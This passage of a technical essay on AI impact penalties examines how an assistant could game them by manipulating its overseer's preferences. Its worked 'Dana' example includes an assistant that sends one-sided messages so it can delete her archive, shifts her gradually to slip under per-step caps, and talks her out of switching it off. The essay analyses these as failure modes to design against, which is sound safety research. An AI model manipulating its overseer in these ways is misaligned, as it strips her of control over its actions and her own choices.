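# Anchoring Impact Penalties to the Preferences an Overseer Would Have Held Without the AI's Influence

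## What impact penalties measure and why they miss changes in the overseer

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent's actions change the world. It addresses an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers can't list everything the system should leave alone. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path unless the designer has specified that it should avoid vases. A good impact penalty would make the robot go around the vase without that instruction.

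The *agent* is the system that acts. The *state* is a description of everything the designer's model includes about the world at a given time step. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes, and a *reward function* returns a number. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less. The *overseer* is the person whose preferences and decisions should direct or correct the agent. Most of the formulas below have no separate symbol for her and include her, if at all, only as part of the state.

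### A baseline and a measure of deviation

A group at DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of an impact penalty into two choices. The designer picks a *baseline*, the state against which to compare the actual one, and a *deviation measure* $d$, which turns the difference into a number. At each step the agent then receives

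$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action led to, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and $\beta$ sets how heavily deviation counts. The weight $\beta$ is what allows useful damage. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty, whereas the few seconds saved by walking through a vase cannot.

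Three baselines are standard. The simplest is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid environment in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline may be penalised for the meal as though it had caused it, and in their tests agents took the dish off the belt. Designers still use the starting state in simple enough settings. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), for example, trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises the weighted distance between the starting and current values of all the others.

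The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will carry it over an edge. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent keeps being penalized after the rescue for as long as the vase is intact. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and they observed it with most of the penalties they tested using this baseline.

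*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, starting from the state the agent has already reached. It penalizes each effect once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. However, it can miss delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage is by then part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate both branches forward with the agent idle and compare them as they unfold. Krakovna and colleagues left open a harder problem, which is that doing nothing may itself be a disaster. For an agent driving on a winding road, the baseline at any moment is a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

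Stepwise inaction has held up reasonably well. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three options and chooses it. More broadly, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes work on side effects as penalising deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

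Krakovna and colleagues' own deviation measure rests on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the best policy needs and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor such as 0.99. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, a little less if the state is a few steps off, and 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

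$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Averaging over all states makes the measure sensitive to the size of the impact. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum when the agent breaks the first vase, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, goals that it does not pursue but could. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for the null action of doing nothing, the penalty is

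$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

The designer divides this penalty by a scale, for instance the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, multiplies by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the task reward. In a made-up example, if the attainable values of two auxiliary goals are 10 and 6 after doing nothing, and 10 and 2 after some action, the penalty is 4, the scale is 16, and the agent loses $0.25\lambda$.

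The absolute value bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from disabling their off-switch. An agent that expects to be switched off can attain almost nothing by doing nothing, so disabling the switch sharply raises its attainable utility, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. They tested the design in five small grid environments, using planning agents with a perfect model of the world. AUP avoided the side effect in all five, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed on the off-switch and on a version of the rescued vase. The auxiliary goals were random functions of the state, and as few as five were enough. This suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve very different goals rise and fall together, so a designer can protect goals without specifying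 them.

### What a persuasive message does to the numbers

Both measures are what *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls *indexical*, meaning that they compare worlds by what the agent itself can attain in them. We can compare a step in which the agent sends its overseer a message that changes what she cares about with a step in which it does nothing.

Relative reachability assigns the message little or no penalty. If the state describes only files, rooms and objects, the agent can reach every state after the message that it could have reached after a silent step, so the penalty is zero. If the state also records the overseer's opinion, the states in which she holds her old opinion take longer to reach, because the agent would have to argue her back. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and five messages needed to win her back, each of those states loses at most about 5 per cent of full reachability,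 and the average loss over all states is smaller still. AUP produces a similar result. If the auxiliary goals concern clean floors and stacked pallets, the agent can clean and stack just as well after the message as before, so every term in the sum stays close to zero.

Naiff and Goel review a related result on *subagents*. An agent under a measure that discourages it from gaining power can build a second agent that gains the power instead, because the formula covers only the first agent's states and actions. A person whom the agent has persuaded is in a similar position, since the measure does not count her later actions as part of the agent's own ability.

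In their usual form, these penalties are close to zero for a change in the overseer that leaves the agent's abilities the same, but they can register persuasion in some cases. Turner and colleagues point out that an AUP agent becomes sensitive to every event that affects an auxiliary goal, so AUP would penalize the message if one of those goals were "the overseer still values the archive." Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagined describing the universe with a huge number of well-chosen variables and requiring the AI to barely change them, and a person's opinion could be one of those variables. Relative reachability would heavily penalize irreversible persuasion if opinions were part of the state. Even without a special auxiliary goal, AUP would penalize a message that persuades the overseer not to switch the agent off, because that message changes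 the agent's own prospects.

More recent designs tend to handle the overseer outside the impact term. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps a version of AUP but ranks it below separate terms for deferring to the human, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth. In its model, the next physical state depends on the current state, the assistant's action and the human's reply, but not on the assistant's message, so the message can affect the impact term only through the human's reply. The truthfulness term does apply to messages, but it measures only whether each sentence is true, so a one-sided selection of true sentences receives a full score.

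Impact penalties can also give a system a motive for manipulation. Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a system that receives one task each day and works out one evening that tomorrow's task will be drastic, such as bringing on an ice age. The system could keep its measured impact low by manipulating its supervisor into asking for the table to be set instead. As Filan understood it, every published method fails this test in its default form. That may be too strong, since a commenter argued that most measures with a stepwise inaction baseline would pass, and Filan first disagreed but then withdrew his reply. In a companion case, the system could talk humans into building destructive nanobots for it, and Filan thought the published methods handled that case well.

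### Dana and the archive

The penalties described so far do not depend on the overseer's preferences. Relative reachability in its plain form gives equal weight to every state, although people value some states far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback. Naiff and Goel argue that an AI's actions might slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the planets over a billion years, and that, measured by displaced mass, the death of every human being would be trivial by comparison. The measure therefore has to include some account of what people value. But the overseer's preferences then become an input to the agent's score, and the agent may be able to change them.

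The following example, which later sections reuse, shows the size of the problem. Dana oversees an assistant that manages her files and can delete an old archive. Her preference for keeping the archive is a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the archive is worth $10w$ to her. Deleting it earns the assistant 4 units on its task. The penalty has weight 1, so it subtracts the archive's full value to Dana, and the assistant's net score for deleting is $4 - 10w$. Keeping the archive scores 0. Dana's weight starts at 0.8. Without the assistant, it would drift to 0.7 for reasons of her own. If the assistant sends her one-sided messages about clutter and storage costs, it falls to 0.1.

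| Dana's weight | When she holds it | Penalty for deleting | Net score for deleting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | At the start | 8 | −4 |
| 0.7 | Later, without the assistant | 7 | −3 |
| 0.1 | Later, after one-sided messages | 1 | +3 |

Deleting the archive yields a net gain whenever $w$ is below 0.4. If the penalty uses the weight Dana holds at the moment of deletion, the assistant's best plan is to send the messages and then delete the archive, for a net gain of 3. The messages incur almost no penalty, for the reasons above. Dana may approve the deletion, and she would be right to under her new weight, because the archive is now worth 1 to her and deleting it gains 4 on the task.

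The remedy examined here is to use a weight that the assistant cannot influence. An overseer's *reference preferences* are the preferences she would have held without the agent's influence. In Dana's case, the reference weight is 0.7. If the penalty values the archive at that weight, deletion scores −3 however many messages the assistant sends, so it gains nothing by sending them. A designer can apply this remedy to the agent's effects on the world or to the shift in the overseer's preferences itself. Either way, the weight of 0.7 is hypothetical, because the real Dana has been reading the assistant's messages.

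Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal above, had already considered this idea in a post on AI control, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He started from the premise that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give a human almost any set of values, so an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences would be expected to install whichever values it finds easiest to satisfy. He explored a way to detect this. Rescaling the candidate values changes which of them is easiest to satisfy, so if the human's final values depend on such arbitrary details of the AI's objective, the AI is probably steering them. This test might expose an AI that turns people into fanatics for one particular goal, but Armstrong saw that it fails against an AI that turns them into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests, because yes-men suit almost any objective. He also mentioned defining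 human preferences counterfactually, but wrote only that it was "not fully clear" how to do this.

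## Two ways to write counterfactual preferences into a penalty

Dana's reference weight of 0.7 can enter the assistant's score in two ways. An *outcome penalty* uses it to value changes in the world, so the penalty for deleting the archive is whatever the archive would have been worth to Dana if she had never read the assistant's messages. A *preference-shift penalty* applies when Dana changes her mind, and depends on how far her actual weight has moved from 0.7. The two are easy to confuse because both compare the real Dana with a hypothetical one.

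### Pricing changes in the world

A penalty that values outcomes must use somebody's preferences at a particular moment, and the choice of moment matters a lot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a variable $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects how she judges an AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. In the paper's example, an AI can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he is persuaded by them, he rates it at +100. If the designer scores each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step, an AI that keeps showing him the theories loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so this is its best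 policy over any horizon longer than two steps. Dana's assistant exploits the same difference between earlier and later preferences when it writes to her about clutter and then deletes the archive.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive, but it ties the AI to whatever Bob wanted when it arrived. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's initial preferences and keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that the user would have come to question.

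Reference preferences are meant to avoid both problems. They can drift for the person's own reasons, as Dana's weight drifts from 0.8 to 0.7, but the AI can't change them. But the mathematics doesn't establish that they are the right preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence on Bob look desirable. Choosing reference preferences is therefore an ethical decision by the designer.

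A template for the formula already exists. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write a general deviation measure that has AUP as a special case:

$$d_{VD}(s_t, s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is how good state $s$ is according to source $x$, $w_x$ is that source's weight, and $f$ turns the difference between the baseline and the actual state into a penalty. AUP uses equal weights and the absolute value. To get an outcome penalty, the designer keeps a single source of value, the overseer's reference preferences, and chooses an $f$ that counts only losses. With $\theta_t$ for the preferences the overseer actually holds at time $t$ and $\theta'_t$ for her reference preferences, this gives

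$$P_{\text{out}}(t) = \max\big(V_{\theta'_t}(s'_t) - V_{\theta'_t}(s_t),\; 0\big)$$

If the archive is present in the baseline state but gone from the actual one, the formula gives the penalty of 7 from the earlier table. The formula doesn't include Dana's actual weight, $\theta_t$, so the messages can't lower the penalty.

One weakness of adding everything up before taking the difference is that gains can cancel losses. Suppose the assistant deletes the archive and also sorts Dana's photographs, and at her reference preferences the sorting is worth 7. The total value of the world is unchanged, so the penalty is zero. A designer can reduce this problem by computing a separate loss for each thing Dana cares about and adding up the losses, but must then list those things.

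### Whose ability the valuation measures

The designer must also decide whose future actions $V_{\theta'}(s)$ assumes, because the value of a state depends on what someone does next and the formula doesn't specify who. AUP uses the agent's actions. If the designer adds Dana's reference preferences to AUP's list of auxiliary goals, the new term measures how well the assistant could satisfy those preferences if it tried.

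The assistant's ability to satisfy Dana's preferences can differ greatly from her own ability to satisfy them. If the assistant moves the archive to an encrypted drive and keeps the only key, Dana can no longer open any of the files. But the assistant could return the archive at any moment, so its own ability to serve her preferences has barely changed. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the loss measured by Dana's ability is the full 7.

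Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take the second approach and score an agent by what its actions do to others. One of their examples is a shared workshop in which an agent takes a tool from the shed and carries it around all shift, long after it has stopped needing it. The agent keeps all of its own options, while everyone else has to wait. Their remedy is an extra reward based on other agents' value functions. In the version closest to an impact penalty, the agent receives the following when it finishes its task:

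$$\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

In this formula, $s'$ is the state in which the agent stops, $s_0$ is the state in which it started, and $\alpha_2$ sets how much the agent cares about others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also discount this term as future reward. $P(V)$ is a probability distribution over value functions, because the agent may not know who else is around or what they want. Because the formula takes the minimum, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start and gains nothing for leaving them better off. They note that the agent might still do harm and then just enough good to balance it, which is the same problem as in the photograph example.

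Measuring the overseer's ability works better for an outcome penalty, but persuasion complicates it. After the assistant's messages, Dana is still able to keep the archive but no longer wants to. A valuation that assumes she will act in the best way for her reference preferences shows no loss until the archive is gone. Valuing outcomes by her reference preferences while predicting her behaviour from her actual ones would be more accurate. If the persuaded Dana has a 90 per cent chance of deleting the archive herself at the next clean-up, the expected loss is $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$, and it counts against the assistant when it sends the messages. Otherwise, the assistant could avoid the penalty by persuading Dana to delete the archive. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, so their formulas don't cover an agent that changes what the others will do.

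### Penalising the shift itself

The preference-shift penalty skips the valuation of outcomes and measures the change in the person:

$$P_{\text{shift}}(t) = k \, d(\theta_t, \theta'_t)$$

The function $d$ is some distance between two sets of preferences, and $k$ is the penalty per unit of distance. For Dana, $d$ can be the difference between the two weights, which is $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ after the messages.

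This term can't protect the archive by itself. An assistant that deletes the archive without saying a word to Dana has shifted nothing, so it pays nothing and keeps its 4 units. The designer has to combine the shift penalty with some penalty on outcomes. The obvious partner is a penalty that uses Dana's current preferences, which are at least easier to find out than hypothetical ones. If the assistant pays for the shift once, persuading and then deleting scores

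$$4 - 10(0.1) - 0.6k = 3 - 0.6k$$

which is negative only when $k$ is greater than 5. A smaller $k$ just makes manipulation more expensive, and the assistant still comes out ahead.

The number 5 depends on details that the designer may not know in advance. If the messages could push Dana's weight all the way to 0, $k$ would have to exceed 5.7. If deletion earned the assistant 6 units instead of 4, $k$ would have to exceed 8.3. The outcome penalty cancels the benefit of persuasion without such tuning, because deleting the archive incurs a penalty of 7 at the reference weight, whatever the messages do.

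The table compares the two designs with the naive penalty on four plans, for $k = 6$. In the last plan, the assistant truthfully tells Dana that another copy of the archive exists, and her weight falls to 0.2.

| Plan | Current weight only | Outcome penalty at 0.7 | Current weight plus shift penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete without persuading | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Persuade, then delete | +3 | −3 | −0.6 |
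| Persuade, keep the archive | 0 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Inform truthfully, then delete | +2 | −3 | −1 |

In the third row, the assistant has talked Dana out of caring about her archive, but the outcome penalty is zero because the archive is still there. This matters most when the manipulation serves another purpose. Suppose Dana plans to switch the assistant off at the end of the month, and staying on would earn it 5 more units. It persuades her to keep it on. Her files are untouched, so an outcome penalty that covers only files is zero and the assistant gains 5. The designer could extend the valuation to cover the shutdown, but if switching the assistant off was worth only 2 to the uninfluenced Dana, the assistant still gains 3. A shift penalty can discourage this if the distance $d$ includes Dana's opinion of the assistant as well as her opinion of the archive.

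The fourth row shows the opposite fault. The assistant told Dana something true and useful, and under the shift penalty it loses 3 units for doing so, whether or not it then deletes anything. The shift from 0.7 to 0.2 is the same size whether a fact or a trick caused it. A heavy shift penalty therefore gives the assistant an incentive to avoid telling Dana anything that might change her mind. The outcome penalty doesn't punish the conversation, but it keeps valuing the archive at 7 after Dana has learned that she doesn't need it.

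The two designs also overlap more than is apparent from their formulas. If $k$ is 10, a unit of preference shift is penalized as much as a unit of weight on the archive. For any weight $w$ up to 0.7, the penalty is then $10w$ for the deletion and $10(0.7 - w)$ for the shift, which adds up to 7. A designer can build this equivalence into the distance itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did so in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by using both a user's induced preferences and the preferences she would otherwise have had to value the items she chose. The two designs therefore differ most in practice for preference shifts that never lead to a change in the world that the designer has thought to value.

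### A budget and a cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a current version of the shift form. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an AI system can't avoid influencing them, and the designer's job is to limit how much. Their *bounded influence* constraint compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$. The gap at time $t$ is

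$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

which is the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to hold under each policy. A policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

so $B$ is a budget for cumulative influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap that applies at every step.

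Because this is a constraint rather than a term in the reward, the designer has to tune $\delta_{\max}$ instead of $k$, and no task reward, however large, can offset a shift beyond the limits. In Dana's case, $\delta_{\max} = 0.3$ would be enough because it keeps her weight at 0.4 or above, and at 0.4 the assistant only breaks even by deleting the archive. But choosing 0.3 requires knowing how much the assistant would gain from the deletion. If it gained 6 units, the break-even weight would be 0.6 and $\delta_{\max}$ would have to be 0.1.

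The cap limits how far a person's weight can get from the reference weight, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.3, the assistant may move Dana from 0.7 to 0.4 in a single step, but a drift of 0.01 a day exceeds the cap after a month. The formula also measures the distance between averages. If the assistant's messages are equally likely to leave Dana at 0.9 or at 0.5, her expected weight is still 0.7 and the measured influence is zero, although she ends up 0.2 away from her reference weight either way.

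The budget can also encourage offsetting. It adds up the gap over all steps, so a lasting change of mind uses some of the budget at every step. A gap of 0.2 that lasts ten steps uses 2 units. If the assistant has moved Dana away from 0.7 by telling her something true, it can use less of the budget by talking her back, but this would undo something she had learned.

Kanwal and Tran's bounded-influence constraint does not penalise influence that stays within its limits. The system in their framework maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, which includes how satisfied her preferences are, and the constraint allows it to use all of its permitted influence to make her easier to satisfy. Their four other requirements, including a rule that the system should not increase the person's factual errors, might exclude some of the worst uses.

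Much of the constraint remains open, as Kanwal and Tran stress, so it is best read as a precise statement of what a designer would have to decide. They do not fix how to represent preferences, which distance to use, or how large $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ should be. Until someone chooses a distance, the two limits don't have units. They also leave the choice of $\pi_0$ to the setting. It might mean minimal intervention in some cases and, for an educational system, what a human tutor would have done. They do not test the constraint in an experiment.

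### Should an impact penalty depend on values at all?

The penalties in this section depend on what a particular person values, which some work on impact measures treats as a mistake. Designers want an impact penalty mainly as insurance in case the agent has learned the wrong values. If the penalty also relies on learned values, the same error may make it fail too. On this view, a good measure is *value-agnostic*, meaning that a designer can compute it without knowing what anyone wants, as with the plain form of relative reachability. Another argument is that a penalty that captured exactly how bad every change was would be as hard to write as a fully aligned objective, because a designer could reverse its sign and have the agent maximise the result.

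The second argument doesn't apply to the outcome penalty above, which counts only losses. An agent that only minimised this penalty could do nothing, which is safe enough but hardly aligned. The penalty can be useful with much less information than a full objective would need.

Purely value-agnostic measures also have problems. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It picks the reaction with the least waste for its output, but that waste might be mostly toxic when another reaction would have released only harmless oxygen. Changing the weight on the penalty doesn't help, since a heavy weight shuts the plant down and a light one risks the toxic release. A commenter on the post *towards a new impact measure* argued that a constant penalty of 1.01 would satisfy a whole list of desiderata for impact measures,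 including value-agnosticism, except the requirement that the measure correspond to a natural concept. The commenter thought it hard for any measure to be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful.

The more promising position is that a penalty may use some information about values, as long as it needs less than full value learning. People who disagree about most things can still agree that wiping someone's archive is serious. A little information may be enough. In Dana's case, the assistant should leave the archive alone whenever her reference weight is above 0.4, so an estimate of 0.5 or 0.95 leads to the same decision as the correct 0.7. Lindner and colleagues accept that a penalty needs some notion of value, but they call specifying it an open problem, because a designer can get handwritten value functions wrong just as easily as a reward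 function.

This answers the worry about how much information a penalty needs, but it does less to keep the assistant's reading of Dana's instructions and the penalty from failing together. If the assistant uses one model of Dana to work out both her instructions and her reference weight, a single error in the model can corrupt both. An assistant that can tamper with the estimate also has no need to persuade her. If the archive contains a lease that Dana has forgotten about, her reference weight may be far too low, which would make every penalty in this section too low. Relative reachability would still penalize the deletion because it is irreversible, but it would barely penalize the messages about clutter. A designer therefore has good reason to keep a value-agnostic term in the reward alongside a penalty based on reference preferences.

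## Choosing what the world without the agent's influence contains

To compute Dana's reference weight, the designer has to choose what replaces the assistant's behaviour in a world without its influence. This replacement is called the *reference policy*. Most designers choose inaction, which could start either on the day Dana installed the assistant or at the present step. A designer could also replace the assistant with random behaviour or a human adviser.

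Suppose the assistant has sent Dana twelve one-sided messages, each lowering her weight by 0.05, from 0.7 to 0.1 in total. The table shows how deleting the archive now scores under each candidate. The weights for random messages and for a human adviser are assumptions about how those would have affected her. The last row applies to an assistant that makes its plan before sending the first message.

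| What replaces the assistant's influence | Reference weight | Penalty for deleting | Net score for deleting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences frozen at the start | 0.8 | 8 | −4 |
| Assistant never switched on | 0.7 | 7 | −3 |
| Assistant inactive from the present step | 0.1 | 1 | +3 |
| Random messages | 0.6 | 6 | −2 |
| Human adviser | 0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Assistant acts on the files, but its effect on Dana is cut | 0.7 | 7 | −3 |

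Only the stepwise reference, in the third row, allows the deletion in this case. The others fail in different circumstances.

### Preferences frozen at the start

The simplest option is to record Dana's preferences before the assistant starts and use that record throughout, so that $\theta'_t = \theta_0$ for every $t$. The designer doesn't need to simulate anything, and nothing the assistant does later can change the record.

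Its main fault is that it treats Dana's own changes of mind as deviations. With $k = 6$, the assistant receives a preference-shift penalty of 0.6 when she naturally drifts to 0.7, and it can avoid the penalty by talking her back up to 0.8. This is the same problem as in the sushi example, with Dana's opinion in place of the dish. Carroll and colleagues used initial preferences as one of two references in their work on recommender systems, but called this very crude. They warned that a system optimised only for closeness to initial preferences would actively try to keep people's preferences from changing.

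Frozen preferences can also favour changing a person in a way he will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and rates every further step at −10. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him one. An outcome penalty based on those preferences would be zero, because Derek has only gained by them. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant doesn't help, since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

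### The agent never switched on

Carroll and colleagues define the *natural reward evolution* as the probability distribution over the courses a person's preferences might take if the AI always did nothing. Of the candidates, it most closely matches the definition of reference preferences.

"Doing nothing" is ambiguous. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish an AI that nobody ever turns on from one that is running but always takes the null action. If Dana had a silent assistant, she might wait for it to warn her that her disk was filling up. If she had no assistant, she would check the disk herself, or perhaps use a different AI system, which would have its own effects on her. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and suggest that designers be especially cautious about influence in settings where it is hardest to define.

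The comparison also has to be about Dana herself, because comparing groups can hide effects on individuals. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered untreated. Similarly, an assistant could lead a hundred users who prefer to keep their archives to prefer deleting them, and a hundred others to switch the other way. The overall distribution of preferences would stay the same, even though the assistant had changed the preferences of two hundred users.

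A more basic difficulty is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces an effect before another cause that would have produced it. Suppose a storage vendor plans a campaign that would bring Dana's weight down to 0.1 in June. In May, the assistant gets her there with its own messages, and the vendor drops her from its list because she has already asked about clearing space. In the world where the assistant was never switched on, her weight is 0.1 from June. If the archive would still have existed in that world, the penalty for deleting it is 1 and the assistant gains 3. The shift penalty is zero because Dana's weight is what it would have been anyway. The assistant only has to wait until June to delete the archive, because the reference weight is still 0.7 in May.

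Taken literally, the reference is correct, because Dana would have held a weight of 0.1 without the assistant's influence. But the assistant did manipulate her, and neither penalty reflects this. The same difficulty arises for the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues found that this definition has the same awkward cases as the study of *actual causation*, or what caused a particular event. They argue that a formal causal analysis can resolve them. One approach is to keep the other cause as it actually was. The vendor never contacted Dana, so the designer removes the assistant's messages, leaves the vendor silent, and gets a weight of 0.7. If the vendor's campaign did run but Dana was already persuaded, the designer would have to hold fixed its lack of effect on her, which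 requires a much more detailed model.

The penalty also discourages an assistant from protecting Dana against the vendor. If the assistant warns her that the campaign is misleading and her weight stays at 0.7, she ends up 0.6 away from her reference weight, and at $k = 6$ it loses 3.6.

The never-switched-on reference also encourages offsetting, as in the example of the rescued vase. When the assistant truthfully tells Dana about the other copy of the archive, her weight falls to 0.2 but the reference stays at 0.7. If the designer applies the shift penalty at every step with $k = 6$, the assistant loses 3 units a step, or 30 over ten steps. If it spends the first two steps persuading Dana that she can't trust the copy, it loses at most 6. The penalty rewards the assistant for moving Dana back towards a preference she had good reason to give up.

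An outcome penalty creates a weaker form of this incentive. It may penalize the assistant for the chance that Dana will now delete the archive herself, though it doesn't directly penalize her change of mind. The assistant can reduce that chance by persuading her not to.

### The agent inactive from the present step

The stepwise reference keeps everything the agent has done so far and uses the preferences the overseer would hold if the agent stopped acting now. This removes the incentive to offset earlier influence. The assistant is penalized once for telling Dana about the copy, and again if it later talks her back to 0.7.

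However, the stepwise reference is weak against gradual influence. For the first message, the penalty compares a weight of 0.65 with a reference of 0.7, and for the second, it compares 0.6 with 0.65. Each gap is 0.05, so a per-step cap of 0.1 allows all twelve messages. By the time the assistant deletes the archive, the reference has fallen to 0.1. If the designer had measured the gap from the never-switched-on reference, the same cap would have ruled out the third message, which brings the gap to 0.15.

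Simulating both branches forward, the usual fix for delayed effects, doesn't solve this. The assistant is idle in both simulations, so neither includes the assistant later deleting the archive. The simulations would show Dana deleting it herself, but the penalty would weight the loss by her latest reference weight. At the twelfth message that weight is 0.15, so the archive counts for only 1.5.

A designer can limit gradual influence by adding up the steps. A budget of 0.3 on the sum of the stepwise gaps would stop the assistant after six messages, with Dana at 0.4. If the shift penalty is proportional to distance, twelve shifts of 0.05 add up to a penalty of $0.6k$, the same as for one shift of 0.6. But if the designer squares the distance, the penalty is $0.36k$ for the one large shift and $12 \times 0.05^2 k = 0.03k$ for the twelve small ones, so the assistant gets a twelfth of the penalty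 by going slowly.

The two penalties can use different references. A designer could value the archive at 0.7, its weight if the assistant had never been switched on, and penalize shifts in Dana's preferences step by step, using a proportional distance. The twelve messages then gain the assistant nothing on the archive and add a penalty of $0.6k$, and the shift penalty no longer rewards it for undoing an honest conversation. This doesn't solve pre-emption for the archive, and the assistant is still penalized for telling the truth.

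### A random policy or a human adviser

Inaction isn't a natural comparison for every system. A recommender system that shows people nothing isn't doing its job, so Carroll and colleagues looked for a different comparison. Ideally, they would have used the preferences a person would develop if she could see and take in all the available content and fully control how her preferences changed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random, which at least removes the recommender's steering.

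For Dana, this could mean drawing messages at random from a pool of articles about file storage. The assistant has no control over the draw, but whoever assembled the pool does. If storage companies wrote most of the articles, random messages will push her weight down. Only the messages should be random, because an assistant that took random actions on her files might delete the archive, and the baseline would then lack the archive.

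Kanwal and Tran's use of a human tutor as the reference extends to other advisory roles. An adviser is expected to change people's minds, so if the reference is a world in which nobody advises Dana, all useful advice counts as a deviation. In the table, a human adviser would have discussed the archive with her and left her at 0.5. The assistant can move her that far without a shift penalty, while deleting the archive still scores −1. Richens and colleagues similarly measure harm against a default action or policy. They would compare a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice.

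The result depends on which adviser the designer imagines. An adviser who disliked clutter might have left Dana at 0.35, and the assistant could then delete the archive for a net gain of 0.5. People also manipulate one another, so a designer who models the adviser on an average salesman allows the assistant to manipulate people as much as that salesman would. This reference works best in professions that already have standards of conduct, because the designer can use those standards instead of inventing an adviser.

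### Cutting the path through the overseer

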